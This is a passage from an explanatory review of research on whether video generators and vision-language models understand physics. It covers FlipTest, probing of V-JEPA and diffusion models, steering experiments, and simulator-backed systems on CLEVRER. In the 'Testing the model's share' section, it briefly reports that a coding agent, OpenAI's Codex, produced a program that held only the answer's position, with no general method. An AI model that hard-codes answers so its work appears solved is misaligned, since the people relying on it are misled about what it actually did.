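The 25% baseline is slightly too high, because guessing would reach it only if the judges could interpret every video. Leaving out the last row raises the combined score to 24% on real pairs and 6% on simulated ones. The simulated score is still far below chance, mainly because the models often generated the same outcome twice.

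Among readable pairs where the two videos showed different outcomes, both videos were correct in 85% of real pairs and 59% of simulated ones. So the generators respond to something relevant in the real scenes. Luo and colleagues suggest they respond to familiar visual cues, such as a cup hanging over a table edge. Some real pairs also require recognizing something, such as whether a brush has paint on it, more than measuring it.

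#### Selective sensitivity and the response curve

A model might change its prediction after any small change to the picture, even an irrelevant one. To check for this, Luo and colleagues made groups of four frames with margins of −3δ, −δ, +δ and +3δ. The three steps between neighbouring frames are the same size, but only the middle one crosses the boundary at zero.

Selective sensitivity is the share of middle steps on which the prediction changes, minus the average share for the outer steps. A perfect model scores 1, and a model that guesses or always predicts the same outcome scores 0.

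The video models had selective sensitivity scores between −0.07 and +0.07, and none was clearly different from 0. Gemini 3.6 Flash, a vision-language model that saw the same frames and answered in words, changed its prediction on 61% of the middle steps and 15% of the outer ones, so its score was 0.46.

The response curve covers a wider range of margins, plotting how often the predicted event, such as the box falling, happens at each value of *m*. For a perfect model, the curve jumps from 0 to 1 at *m* = 0. The three video models Luo and colleagues tested this way had almost flat curves: the event was at most six percentage points more common beyond the boundary than before it. Two vision-language models had S-shaped curves with differences of 58 and 62 points, although they started predicting the event too early.

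The flat curves are the most damaging finding for the video models, whose results did not vary with the margin even at the ends of the range. A model with slightly imprecise perception would fail near the boundary but do better further away, as the vision-language models did.

### Choosing an outcome and drawing it

A video model could fail FlipTest because it can't predict the outcome or because it can't render it. Luo and colleagues separated these causes by stating the correct outcome in the prompt, for example "the box tips over the edge and falls to the floor". This raised the average pair accuracy of Gemini Omni Flash 1.1 from 18.3% to 73.7%.

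| Model and condition | Real pairs solved (%) |
|---|---|
| Gemini Omni Flash 1.1, neutral prompt | 31.3 |
| Gemini Omni Flash 1.1, told the outcome | 86.7 |
| Gemini 4 Argon, answering in text | 87.3 |
| Gemini 4 Argon, measuring the image with code | 93.3 |

The scores with the outcome in the prompt are slightly more lenient because they come from one judge instead of two. With that judge alone, Gemini Omni Flash 1.1 solves 34.7% of the real pairs with the neutral prompt. Stating the outcome therefore raises its score by about 52 points, while problems with drawing lower it by at most 13. On simulated pairs, the model solves only 60.7% even with the outcome in the prompt. Some of those failures may be judging errors, since one judge agreed with human labels on only 79% of a sample of 600 videos.

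The text and code results show that the frames contain enough information to predict most outcomes, but they do not show that the video models extract it. The neutral prompt mentions both outcomes, so its wording may lead a generator to favour one. That could explain why each model tended towards a fixed outcome on each task, but it would also mean that the picture had little influence on the prediction.

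These results count against the argument that learning to continue videos forces a model to learn what makes things happen, at least for current generators. However, FlipTest covers a narrow set of cases, with a single starting frame, mostly rigid objects, and one factor deciding each outcome. It also can't rule out that a model's activations contain the margin even though its videos don't depend on it.

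### Surprise at impossible events

Violation-of-expectation tests use a model's prediction errors instead of asking it to choose an outcome. The IntPhys benchmark has matched clips that look the same until an object vanishes, changes shape or abruptly reverses its path in one of them. The later IntPhys 2 is harder, with moving cameras, changing shadows and objects that pass behind others.

V-JEPA models predict internal features of a clip instead of pixels, so researchers measure their surprise as the error in those predictions. In the 2025 study *Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos*, V-JEPA consistently distinguished physically possible clips from impossible ones. Pixel-prediction models and vision-language models of the time performed near chance. Every version of V-JEPA performed above chance, including one trained on only a week of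 unique video.

This ability almost disappeared on IntPhys 2. *Learning Intuitive Physics May Require More than Visual Data* (Su, LeGris and colleagues, 2025) tested three V-JEPA models and one pixel-predicting model. The models scored between 50% and 54%, compared with 96.44% for people. The highest-scoring model, which came from the earlier study, had trained on 128 hours of video, while V-JEPA 2 had trained on more than 1.7 million hours and scored 52%.

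Su and colleagues also plotted surprise frame by frame for two pairs of clips. The curves for the possible and impossible versions were so similar that small random differences could decide which had the higher average. This similarity is only weak evidence that V-JEPA lacks information about the violation, because camera movements and shadows are also hard to predict, and the errors they cause may hide any extra error from the impossible event.

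### Reading activations with a probe

A probe avoids this problem because it learns which activations matter. The simplest kind, a linear probe, gives each clip a score *s* = *w* · *h* + *b*, where *h* is the list of activations, *w* gives a weight to each one, and *b* is a constant. Researchers use labelled clips to choose the weights so that a positive score means "impossible", without changing the video model. They then test the probe on other clips.

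In *Interpreting Physics in Video World Models*, Joseph, Garrido and colleagues (2026) trained a probe on every layer of V-JEPA 2. On IntPhys, the probes' accuracy was near 50% in the early layers and rose sharply to 85–95% about a third of the way through the network. It peaked in the middle layers, then declined towards the output.

Punzo, Caselli and colleagues compared models with different kinds of training in *How Do Video Foundation Models Encode Intuitive Physics?* (June 2026). VideoMAE learns by reconstructing hidden pixels. LTX-Video is a diffusion model, which generates video by starting from random noise and removing it in steps. The researchers used both linear probes and attentive probes, which are small networks that can compare different places and moments in a clip.

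The table shows the percentage of IntPhys 2 scenes and of minimal pairs that each probe got right. The pairs come from Minimal Video Pairs and cover only questions about whether an event is plausible. A probe gets an IntPhys 2 scene right only if it scores both possible clips as more plausible than both impossible ones, which would happen one time in six with random scores.

| Model | IntPhys 2, linear | IntPhys 2, attentive | Pairs, linear | Pairs, attentive |
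|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance | 16.7 | 16.7 | 25.0 | 25.0 |
| V-JEPA | 48.4 | 64.7 | 47.5 | 95.0 |
| V-JEPA 2 | 38.6 | 66.0 | 47.9 | 94.4 |
| VideoMAE | 31.4 | 73.9 | 35.8 | 91.9 |
| LTX-Video | 49.7 | 48.4 | 50.2 | 83.0 |

All of these scores are well above chance, including those on IntPhys 2, where measuring surprise had revealed almost nothing. No kind of training consistently scored best. LTX-Video matched V-JEPA with linear probes but came last with attentive ones. Small differences on IntPhys 2 mean little because the test set has only 51 scenes, so the 8-point gap between VideoMAE and V-JEPA 2 amounts to four scenes.

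An attentive probe can learn a good deal by itself, so Punzo and colleagues also trained some on randomly assigned labels. Those probes scored at about chance level, which shows that the probes can't score well on just any labels, but they could still be using a shortcut that correlates with the true ones. Shuffling the frames lowered scores on the minimal pairs by 14 to 49 points, so the order of events mattered there. But on IntPhys 2, the attentive probe for the newer V-JEPA 2.1 scored the same with shuffled frames, so it can't have relied on following an object's path in the right order.

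#### Plausibility in diffusion models

Another June 2026 paper, *The Invisible Hand of Physics* (Esmati, Nath and colleagues), found a clearer signal in diffusion models than in V-JEPA. The researchers ran a generator backwards from an existing clip to noise, in 100 steps, to approximate the activations it would have had if it had produced the clip. Linear probes then used these activations to classify each clip as possible or impossible.

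For clips from IntPhys and a similar benchmark, InfLevel, average accuracy was 81.27% for the generator Wan and 71.36% for a V-JEPA 2 model. A less precise backward run, with 20 steps instead of 100, reduced the accuracy for Wan from 82% to 57%, although the reconstructed videos still looked good.

Part of Wan's lead over V-JEPA 2 may come from averaging. Esmati and colleagues averaged the diffusion models' scores over all layers, and they appear to have done the same for V-JEPA 2. Joseph and colleagues had found V-JEPA 2's early layers to be near chance, which would lower its average. For example, if a third of the layers score 50% and the rest 85%, the average is about 73%. Wan's best layer reached 88.90%, within the range that Joseph and colleagues found for V-JEPA 2's best layers. Both kinds of model clearly contain readable information about plausibility, but the evidence that diffusion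 models contain more is weak.

### Whether the model adds the information

A separate network compresses the video before Wan processes it. A linear probe on the compressed clip performed at chance, so Esmati and colleagues concluded that Wan constructs the physical information itself. They write that such models "know more than they show", since a model's activations can indicate whether a clip is plausible even when the model's own videos break the laws of physics.

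*Probing Physics in Motion Diffusion Models Against Their Own Estimate* (Ghorbani, November 2026) found that the information was already in the compressed clip. A linear probe picked the impossible clip in 78% of IntPhys pairs, using the size of the change from one frame to the next in each small region. Picking from a pair is easier than judging clips one at a time, so this figure isn't directly comparable with the 81% for Wan.

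A linear probe could miss this information. Suppose an object's disappearance changes a value by +1 against a dark background and by −1 against a light one, and the value otherwise stays at 0. With equal numbers of dark and light backgrounds, the average change is 0 for both possible and impossible clips, and no single weight separates them. A probe given the absolute value of the change can separate them perfectly.

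Ghorbani's result also suggests that a probe on IntPhys might detect the abrupt local change that occurs when an object vanishes. A detector of abrupt changes could score well without predicting where objects should go. It remains unclear whether the probes on Wan's own activations depended on this cue.

Ghorbani's main experiments used models that generate human motion from text. The positions of the joints are known exactly, so he could calculate whether a figure was balanced, in flight or falling at the right rate. At each step, these models also estimate the finished motion. Probes on the activations seemed to predict the final balance and flight better than this estimate did, but when he gave both an equally flexible and well-tuned probe, the activations added at most 0.01 to the score.

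The exception was how fast a jumping body would fall. Early in the process, activations from one of the models let the probe explain about eight percentage points more of the variation, and this advantage faded as the estimate improved. So a model can hold physical information that its current estimate doesn't yet show, but Ghorbani found this for only one of the quantities he tested. The more general claim that models hold information missing from their output needs an equally careful comparison between activations and output.

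### Position, speed and force

Detecting that something is wrong with a clip is different from representing the quantities that decide the outcome. Esmati and colleagues tested whether models represent such quantities, using simulated videos of a ball in flight. Linear probes recovered the ball's starting position almost perfectly from all three diffusion models, and explained 88% to 99% of the variation in its starting velocity.

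In V-JEPA 2, Joseph and colleagues could read an object's speed from the early layers, but its direction only from about a third of the way through the model. They also found that the weights of the probe for direction were nearly perpendicular to those of the probe for plausibility, so the two probes relied on almost unrelated combinations of activations. They infer that, unlike a physics engine, the models don't reuse one set of physical variables for different tasks.

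Nearly perpendicular probes for direction and plausibility don't show that a model judges plausibility without using direction. If objects move left and right equally often in both possible and impossible clips, direction alone doesn't predict plausibility, so the two probes should be nearly perpendicular even in a model that uses direction to check whether a path is possible.

A video clip shows position and velocity but usually not force. A stiff door and a loose one can open in exactly the same way but require different pushes. In *Can Visual World Models See Force?* (November 2026), Tristram, Killeen and Navab trained probes on 13 models, using videos of people and robots handling objects and measurements of the force applied. The study's three parts covered when contact happens, how the force changes during contact, and how large the force is.

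Probes could detect when contact happened from the activations of most models, even those that process one image at a time, but could predict the size of the force from only a few. V-JEPA 2.1 gave the best force predictions, with its activations explaining 17% of the variation in force during contact in one dataset and 13% in the other. In the first dataset, most probes were less accurate than always guessing the average force. Extra training on robot data did not reliably improve the results.

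Even the models' success at detecting contact is partly due to information about the task. In the larger dataset, the better models gave a random moment with contact a higher force estimate than a random moment without it about 75% of the time. A baseline that predicted the typical force for each task, without using the video, did so 68% of the time.

The low scores for the size of the force don't establish that the information is absent. The probe was very simple, and a more complex one can recover much more. In Punzo and colleagues' tests of V-JEPA, a linear probe solved about half of the minimal pairs and an attentive probe solved nearly all of them. Some of the force may also be impossible to infer from the video. But when Tristram and colleagues trained V-JEPA 2.1 on force measurements from the larger dataset, the share of variation explained there rose from 10% to 23%. The videos therefore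 contained some information about force that the probe could not read from the original model.

### Readable or used

A probe can succeed for several reasons. The model may use the information to make its predictions, or it may contain the information without this affecting its predictions. Kim and colleagues found the second case in at least some vision-language models, using questions about playback speed. The probe may also detect something that correlates with the physical property, such as an abrupt change in the picture, instead of the property itself.

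Researchers can tell these apart by changing the activations and seeing how this affects the prediction. Three studies from 2026 did this, but none altered a quantity that decides the outcome and then had an independent judge check the resulting video.

The weakest study is Alam (2026), *Causal Physics Steering in Video World Models via Concept Activation Vectors*. Alam trained a linear probe on the sixth of VideoMAE's 12 layers and added a multiple of the probe's weights to the activations. The probe then classified every test clip as impossible, or as possible when the change went the other way. This was inevitable because the probe's score is *w* · *h* + *b*, so adding a large enough multiple of *w* to *h* always makes it positive. Alam also reports that changes after the sixth layer had no effect, and takes this to show where the model represents physics, but those changes couldn't have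 affected the probe because it reads the sixth layer.

Esmati and colleagues added noise to one block of layers at a time while a generator produced a video, then measured how plausible the result was. In Wan, noise in the early blocks reduced plausibility the most, although plausibility was easiest to read from block 22 of 30. The part of a network where information is easiest to read can therefore have less influence on the result than other parts. However, noise disrupts everything a block does, and plausibility was again measured with probes on the model's activations.

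Joseph and colleagues made a more specific change, suppressing the comparisons that certain parts of the network make between nearby places and moments in a video. The models then did much worse on physical and temporal tasks but classified still images about as well as before. They therefore need this processing for those tasks, but it may support the perception of movement in general. The experiment used encoders, which don't generate video, so it can't show what decides the outcome in a generated video.

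A direct test could use FlipTest's simulated boxes, for which the margin is known exactly:

1. Train a probe to read *m* from a generator's activations.
2. Give the generator a frame in which the box should stay on the desk, and shift its activations just enough that the probe reads a positive margin.
3. Let the generator finish the video, and have judges who know nothing about the shift decide whether the box falls.
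4. Repeat the test with equally large shifts in random directions, and with shifts that change the margin without crossing zero.

If the box fell only when the shift moved the margin across zero, the generator would be using a representation of the overhang. That would be strong evidence for the prediction view, because the model's output would depend on the quantity that decides the real outcome. If the shift had no effect, the generator might be ignoring the overhang, or the probe might have detected something correlated with the overhang, such as how much of the desk is visible. Testing the probe on frames from new camera angles could help distinguish these cases.

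For current generators, the first step alone would help explain why the generated outcome usually stays the same when FlipTest changes the margin by changing the picture. If a probe could accurately read the margin from an open model such as Wan2.2, including on new scenes and from new angles, the model would contain the deciding information but not use it to generate the outcome. If even flexible probes failed, the information was probably lost before it could affect the video.

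## Whether an answer obtained by running a simulation counts as understanding

CLEVRER and CRAFT answer their counterfactual questions by removing the object and running a simulation. A model that is given only a video can try much the same method, but it first has to rebuild the scene in a simulator. In 2026, systems that work this way scored higher on CLEVRER than GPT-5.5 did when it answered directly. Each system combines a vision-language model with a good deal of other software, so researchers can disagree about how much of the score reflects the model's own understanding of physics.

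### From a video clip to a simulation

Yang, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *PhysMind*, built one such system around Gemini 3 Flash, a vision-language model from Google. They trained no part of it on CLEVRER. If the question is what would happen without the sphere, the system does the following:

1. A program called SAM 3 outlines every object and follows it from frame to frame. Gemini labels each object's colour, material and shape.
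2. Other programs estimate distances from the camera, build a three-dimensional model of each object, and work out its position and orientation in every frame.
3. A fitting program searches for the starting speeds, friction, bounciness and mass ratios that best reproduce the recorded paths.
4. Gemini receives the question, matches "the sphere" to one of the tracked objects, and calls a tool that removes it.
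5. The system recalculates the motion of the remaining objects and lists their collisions.
6. Gemini compares the list with the answer options and accepts or rejects each one.

For a predictive question, the system leaves the scene unchanged and continues the motion past the end of the clip.

Most physics engines move objects forward in small time steps. PhysMind instead uses a formula for each stretch of motion between collisions. An object sliding at speed *v* over a surface with friction coefficient μ slows at a constant rate μ*g*, where *g* is the acceleration of gravity. It stops after *v*/(μ*g*) seconds, having travelled *v*²/(2μ*g*) metres. At 1 metre per second and μ = 0.1, it stops after about 1.02 seconds and 0.51 metres. When objects collide, their speeds change instantly by an amount that depends on their masses and bounciness. If a sphere hits a resting cube of equal mass head-on,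 with a bounciness of 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1, the cube leaves with three quarters of the sphere's original speed and the sphere keeps one quarter.

A collision reveals only the ratio of the two objects' masses. If removing an object would make two others collide for the first time, the clip may contain no evidence about which of them is heavier. PhysMind then uses typical values for the material, or values from similar-looking objects, so some of its counterfactual answers depend partly on prior knowledge.

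*Asking the World* (Zeng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes the same research group's next system, which gives the model more choice. Gemini receives the questions before it builds the scene. It selects the relevant objects, classifies each as rigid, soft, cloth, rope or liquid, and can revise the scene if the simulation doesn't match the clip. In one example, it replaced a rigid object with a soft one after the video showed the object changing shape. The system also has a physics engine that can handle all of these materials. To fit the unknown quantities, a search program tries many combinations of values, keeps those that best reproduce the clip, and then tries similar combinations.

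### CLEVRER scores with and without simulation

Both studies used 1,000 CLEVRER validation videos with 4,280 questions and 14,228 answer options, and neither included descriptive questions. Their scores for the comparison models are identical to two decimal places, so the questions are almost certainly the same and the results are comparable. The table shows the percentage of whole questions answered correctly.

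| System | Explanatory | Predictive | Counterfactual | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 7.19 | 25.40 | 9.75 | 11.26 |
| Gemini 3 Flash, answering directly | 50.32 | 42.71 | 16.63 | 34.32 |
| GPT-5.5, answering directly | 77.21 | 85.71 | 51.33 | 67.24 |
| PhysMind | 76.97 | 66.96 | 70.58 | 72.55 |
| Asking the World | 83.87 | 88.60 | 75.16 | 80.82 |

The fairest comparison is between Gemini alone, which had a counterfactual score of 16.63%, and Gemini inside PhysMind, which scored 70.58%. GPT-5.5 was at a disadvantage because it received only eight frames from each five-second clip and could have missed collisions that happened between frames.

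PhysMind's overall lead over GPT-5.5 also depends on the mix of questions. The scores imply that about 44% of the questions were counterfactual and only 16% predictive. If the three types counted equally, PhysMind would score 71.5% and GPT-5.5 71.4%. Asking the World would still lead GPT-5.5 by 11 points.

#### Why PhysMind did worse on prediction

PhysMind scored almost 19 points lower than GPT-5.5 on predictive questions. Yang and colleagues point out that a model can often answer these by extending motion that is already visible. But part of the gap comes from the question format, which pairs one right option with one wrong one. Judging from the scores, PhysMind accepted both options or neither on about 31% of predictive questions, compared with 10% for GPT-5.5. When each option counts separately, the gap shrinks to about 8 points (82.32% for PhysMind and 90.69% for GPT-5.5).

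The length of the simulation may also have mattered. PhysMind normally runs the simulation for 20% longer than the clip, which adds one second for CLEVRER, but the predictive questions cover the two seconds after the clip. Gemini could request a longer run, but if it didn't, the system would miss any collision in the last of those two seconds.

Prediction on CLEVRER may not require accurate physics. Zeng and colleagues tested a version of their system on 100 scenes with default values in place of fitted ones. It answered 97.14% of the predictive questions correctly, slightly more than the 94.29% it scored with fitted values. On counterfactual questions, it scored 1.08% with default values and 75.14% with fitted ones.

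#### What the simulation adds

The counterfactual gains come mostly from simulating the altered scene. When Yang and colleagues gave Gemini the objects' recovered paths but no simulation, its counterfactual score on 100 scenes fell from 71.89% to 16.22%. In a similar test, Zeng and colleagues gave Gemini the detected objects, their tracks and the geometry of the scene, and it scored 9.73%, about the same as guessing. Even with a detailed record of what happened, Gemini could rarely work out what would have happened without one of the objects.

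However, a model trained on CLEVRER can score well on it without a simulator. In *Does the Model Use What It Cites?*, Gajjar and Subramaniakuppusamy (2026) trained models with two to three billion parameters on questions from CLEVRER and a set of real videos. One model got 90.6% of its CLEVRER answers right when each option counted separately. Asking the World scored 91.28% on that measure, although the two sets of questions differ and about a tenth of the small model's items were descriptive.

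Training can also raise scores without improving a model's use of the video. In *What Do Verifiable Rewards Teach Video-Language Models About Time?* (2026), training raised a four-billion-parameter model's accuracy on 105 counterfactual CLEVRER questions by 19 points with the video and by 20 points without it. This concern applies less to PhysMind and Asking the World, which were not trained on the benchmark.

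### Real scenes, other materials and hidden properties

Zeng and colleagues also filmed 60 short scenes and asked one question about each. These are the numbers of correct answers:

| Scene | Question type | Asking the World | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Billiards (20) | Counterfactual | 17 | 7 | 4 |
| Bouncing balls (20) | Predictive | 14 | 9 | 12 |
| Toy cars (20) | Predictive | 12 | 10 | 4 |
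| All (60) | | 43 | 26 | 20 |

Asking the World scored 71.67% overall and GPT-5.5 scored 43.33%. That gap is unlikely to be due to chance, but 10 of the 17 extra correct answers come from billiards. On the 40 predictive questions, Asking the World got 26 right and GPT-5.5 got 19, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

Billiards is also the real scene most like CLEVRER, with hard objects colliding on a flat surface. People judged the correct answers to these counterfactual questions by watching recordings from several angles, and Zeng and colleagues kept only the questions that these observers could answer with high confidence. This makes the answer key more reliable, but it probably also removes questions where a small error in a fitted speed would change the result.

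Asking the World did not keep its advantage on counterfactual questions in ContPhy, which simulates liquids, ropes, cloth and soft balls. It scored 63.03% on those questions, compared with 69.49% for GPT-5.5, although its overall score was higher, at 70.56% compared with 67.03%.

PhysMind did little better than chance on Physion++, where the answer depends on hidden properties such as mass and friction. It was right on 59.64% of 384 clips, when guessing would get 50%, and it got only six more clips right than GPT-5.5. Some of the clips come in pairs with the same starting layout but different hidden properties and opposite outcomes. PhysMind got both clips right in 27.09% of pairs, when guessing would get 25%. Physion++ is simulated too, so a simulated test is not automatically easy for a system that simulates. PhysMind's formulas cover free flight and sliding in a straight line but are less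 suited to complicated rotation or to several objects that stay in contact.

Even on CLEVRER's plain scenes, most of PhysMind's errors came from rebuilding the scene. Yang and colleagues examined all 117 wrong answers from 100 scenes:

| Source of the error | Wrong answers |
|---|---|
| Finding objects or their positions | 37 |
| Fitting the observed motion | 33 |
| Small errors in a path that grew over time | 23 |
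| Objects that were barely visible | 15 |
| Other | 9 |

These figures suggest Gemini rarely made mistakes when the simulation was correct. However, Yang and colleagues assigned each error to the earliest visible fault, so the count leaves out Gemini's later mistakes on the same question. Real scenes with clutter and shadows would probably make the reconstruction harder.

### Simulating with generated video

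*Integrating Simulation and Chain-of-thought Reasoning in Multimodal-Language Models For Physical Reasoning* (Wang, Bigelow and colleagues, October 2026) replaced the physics engine with a video generator. It used questions about bouncing balls and flowing liquids, such as which container a liquid would flow into if a pink stick were not in the way. An image generator removed the stick from the first frame, a fine-tuned video generator continued the scene, and a vision-language model answered from the new video.

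On counterfactual questions about liquids, this method beat reasoning in words by 10 points with Gemini 3 Pro and by 17 points with a small Qwen model. The gain with Gemini may depend on its reasoning effort setting, because it scored 54.1% on these questions when it read the generated videos with low effort but 43.5% with high effort.

Simulation was less accurate than reasoning in words on questions about properties, such as whether one ball is more elastic than another. The gap was 27 points on the bouncing-ball questions of this kind. The original clip already contains the evidence about a ball's properties, and a generated continuation may add only errors. Results on predictive questions were mixed.

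Asking the World, by contrast, scored 81.73% on ContPhy's property questions, compared with 75.47% for GPT-5.5. Its engine contains fitted values for quantities such as density, which the model can look up, whereas a generated video contains no such values. The October result is therefore a reason to doubt that generated video helps with property questions, but it does not show that simulation in general makes them harder.

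Wang and colleagues also trained a small network to choose between simulation and reasoning in words. With Gemini 3 Pro, it chose simulation for 48% of counterfactual questions and 28% of property questions, although it wasn't given the question types. They compare this to a theory in psychology that people simulate an event when the extra accuracy is worth the effort and otherwise use simpler rules.

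### Scoring the simulation itself

A correct answer doesn't show whether the simulation behind it was accurate. *VisPhyWorld* (Liang, Ku and colleagues, 2026) therefore scored models on their reconstruction of an event. The models received two frames from a clip and a list of the objects in it, and had to write a program that would recreate the whole event. Unlike PhysMind's model, which calls ready-made tools, they had to write the scene as code and choose the physical values themselves.

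The benchmark has 209 simulated scenes. Liang and colleagues tested GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 by comparing the values in the programs with the true values. Newer models have since replaced all three.

| Quantity | Average true value | Average error, by model |
|---|---|---|
| Gravity | 9.82 | 0 |
| Bounciness | 0.15 | 0.16 to 0.18 |
| Friction | 0.40 | 0.10 to 0.11 |
| Mass of moving objects | 1.25 | 0.15 to 0.59 |
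| Starting speed | 2.59 | 1.69 to 2.39 |

The perfect score for gravity shows only that the models knew the usual value. Their errors in speed were large, at 65% to 92% of the average speed. The figures for bounciness are harder to interpret because two early frames may not show a bounce. It would also help to compare the models with a program that used the same typical friction and bounciness in every scene. If its errors were as small as the models' errors, there would be no reason to think that the models had estimated these values from the pictures.

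Comparing the videos is also difficult. One common measure is how much the movement in the new video differs from that in the original. A Qwen model had the lowest error, but people and an AI judge gave its videos low ratings, and some were static or empty. Liang and colleagues also report that objects often stayed still or passed through each other when models had to animate a scene without a physics engine. But GPT-5's movement error was about the same with a physics engine (31.08) as with simple drawing software (30.06), so the evidence for a difference between the two comes mainly from looking at examples.

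*PhySimCode* (2026) argues that writing code to regenerate a video is a stronger test of physical understanding than answering questions about it. Writing the code does require a model to specify the scene in detail, but a program that reproduces a clip perfectly can still give the wrong counterfactual answer. For example, if two balls never touch in the clip, the program will match the video whichever ball it makes heavier. But the balls' masses would affect where they go if removing a third object made them collide. To test causal reasoning, researchers would also need to change something in the program and check the new outcome.

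### Does the credit belong to the model or the engine?

The case for crediting the model with understanding is that setting up a simulation takes causal reasoning. Whoever sets it up has to decide which objects matter, which quantities affect their motion and what to change. The physics engine then does the arithmetic. Similarly, an engineer who tests a bridge design with software still understands bridges if she chose the right model of the bridge and can tell when a result is absurd. If Battaglia and colleagues are right that people have an "intuitive physics engine", people also answer such questions by running simulations in their heads.

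A simulation also gives stronger evidence of where an answer came from than a written explanation does. Without the simulation, Gemini's counterfactual score fell to near chance. By contrast, Gajjar and Subramaniakuppusamy tested models that name the parts of the video they are relying on, and blacking out those parts changed only 9.7% of the correct CLEVRER answers. Blacking out equally large areas elsewhere in the same frames changed 4.5%.

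In PhysMind, however, Yang and colleagues made most of the important choices. They decided that speed, friction, bounciness and mass ratios matter. A counterfactual question names the object to remove, and removing an object is the only change the system can make. For explanatory questions, they instruct Gemini to treat an earlier collision as a plausible cause of a later one if both involve the same object, which is close to the rule behind CLEVRER's answer key. Gemini needs little causal reasoning to follow these instructions.

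The engine also has a large effect on the score. Zeng and colleagues kept the same model and fitting method but varied how the system calculated motion. Its score on 100 CLEVRER scenes was 53.56% with PhysMind's formulas, 73.79% with the MuJoCo engine and 82.76% with their own engine.

Critics can also object that CLEVRER's videos were made with a physics engine, which gives a similar engine an unfair advantage. None of these versions used Bullet, the engine behind CLEVRER, but they treat the objects in much the same way, as rigid bodies that slide and collide. The billiards result shows that simulation can work for real scenes too, while ContPhy and Physion++ show that its advantage shrinks or disappears when the scene is harder to model. The evidence so far suggests that its success depends more on how well the engine suits the scene than on whether the scene is real.

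Asking the World gives better evidence that the model itself contributes, because Gemini makes more of the decisions. On the 100 CLEVRER scenes, building and running a simulation once raised the score from 42.07% to 75.40%, and letting Gemini revise the simulation and run further tests added 6.9 points. On ContPhy, where choosing how to represent a material is harder, the revisions and further tests added about as much as the first simulation did (8.9 points compared with 7.7).

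Some physical questions don't need a physics engine. Luo and colleagues found with FlipTest that adding one makes almost no difference when a single threshold decides the outcome. In CLEVRER, by contrast, removing an object can change a whole chain of collisions.

#### Testing the model's share

A program's output doesn't show whether the program or the model that wrote it worked out the answer. *Solve Vision with Code* (Luo, Yu and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a puzzle in which the model must choose the next circle in a growing sequence. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, wrote a program that measured circles 21, 39 and 57 pixels wide and calculated that the next should be 75. OpenAI's Codex chose the same circle and got the same score, but its program contained only the position of the answer. Running each program on a new puzzle shows which one contains a general method,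 although Codex may have used one before writing its program.

Researchers could run a similar test in physics by giving a model a faulty engine, such as one in which objects always stick together when they collide. A model that understands collisions should detect that the simulation doesn't match the clip, and either repair the engine or reject its answer. If the model confidently reported the false result, it would be relying on the engine for its physics. Asking the World lets Gemini correct a poor match, but does not test it with an engine whose laws are wrong.

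#### What remains for the model alone

The results support the claim that, with good tracking and a suitable engine, Gemini 3 Flash can match a question to the objects in a scene, choose a useful simulation and interpret its output. They do not show that it can work out a chain of collisions by itself, and its near-chance scores on counterfactual questions without the engine suggest that it usually can't.

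GPT-5.5 has a stronger claim to understanding than the two systems that used simulators, because it correctly answered 51% of CLEVRER's counterfactual questions and 69% of ContPhy's without one. Random guessing would get about 10% and 13%. Neither study tested GPT-5.5 without the video, so some of its success may come from the wording of the questions. The studies also did not test the newer GPT-6 models. Those models did much better than GPT-5.6-Sol on DominoBench without hints, so adding a simulator may help the best models of late 2026 less.

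## Whether success carries over to new scenes and other tests

GPT-5.5 answered about half of CLEVRER's counterfactual questions without a simulator, but every CLEVRER clip shows similar plain, solid objects on a similar tabletop. A model that can reason about collisions should also handle changes in the scenery, objects or wording. If two tests measure the same ability, models that do well on one should usually do well on the other.

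How well a system does on new scenes depends on how much they differ from the ones it trained on. PHYRE has 25 templates with 100 puzzles each, so researchers can test a system on new puzzles from familiar templates or on unfamiliar templates. The score is higher when a system needs fewer attempts. Solving every puzzle on the third attempt earns about 76%, and solving every puzzle on the tenth earns 50%. Melnik and colleagues report that a standard baseline scored 77% on familiar templates and 37% on unfamiliar ones, which is like needing 18 attempts instead of three. By late 2023, the best published scores were 86% on familiar templates and 56% on unfamiliar ones. In CRAFT's hard setting, which also uses unfamiliar layouts, the video networks lost their lead on counterfactual questions.

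### Specialist systems for CLEVRER

Researchers designed the first successful CLEVRER systems for that benchmark alone, and their scores are now history. Yi and colleagues published one of them, Neuro-Symbolic Dynamic Reasoning (NS-DR), with the dataset. *Neuro-Symbolic AI* (2021) describes its four parts:

1. An object detector goes through 25 frames of the clip, one at a time, and lists the objects.
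2. A translation network turns the question into a short program.
3. A dynamics predictor, which is in effect a learned physics engine, supplies the objects' positions, paths and collisions.
4. An executor runs the program on this information and returns the answer.

The first three parts of NS-DR learn from data, but programmers wrote the logic of the fourth by hand. Training NS-DR also requires labelled objects and correct programs. Its successor DCL, from *Grounding Physical Concepts of Objects and Events Through Dynamic Visual Reasoning* (2021), needs the programs but not the object labels.

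In *Attention over learned object embeddings enables complex visual reasoning*, Ding, Hill and colleagues (2020) dropped the programs as well. Their network, Aloe, splits each frame into objects and describes each object with a list of numbers. A transformer, the type of network behind modern language models, then compares every object in every frame with every other object and with the words of the question. During training, Aloe also fills in objects hidden from some frames. Its only training labels are the correct answers.

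The table shows the percentage of whole questions that each system answered correctly.

| Question type | MAC with object information | NS-DR | DCL | Aloe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Descriptive | 86.4 | 88.1 | 90.7 | 94.0 |
| Explanatory | 22.3 | 79.6 | 82.8 | 96.0 |
| Predictive | 42.9 | 68.7 | 82.0 | 87.5 |
| Counterfactual | 25.1 | 42.2 | 46.5 | 75.6 |

Aloe's counterfactual score is about the same as the 75.16% that Asking the World reached in 2026 with a physics engine and no training on CLEVRER. Aloe's result showed that a network can do well on these questions without hand-written logic. When Ding and colleagues replaced its object representations with ordinary image features, the counterfactual score fell to 32.4%, so Aloe needed the scene to be divided into objects.

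However, many of the counterfactual questions are easier than they look. Ding and colleagues found that in about 47% of them, the removed object had not hit anything, so removing it does not affect the other objects. Aloe scored 59.8% on the rest, which implies about 93% on the easy ones.

### What the specialists could do elsewhere

Ding and colleagues also used Aloe's design for two other tests. In CATER, the task is to locate an object after other objects have covered and carried it. In ACRE, a machine lights up if at least one of the objects on it is a "Blicket", and the task is to work out from six pictures whether a new combination would light it. Aloe matched or beat most of the specialist models on both tests. But the researchers retrained it for each one, so the results show that the design is flexible, not that what Aloe learned about collisions helped it on other tests.

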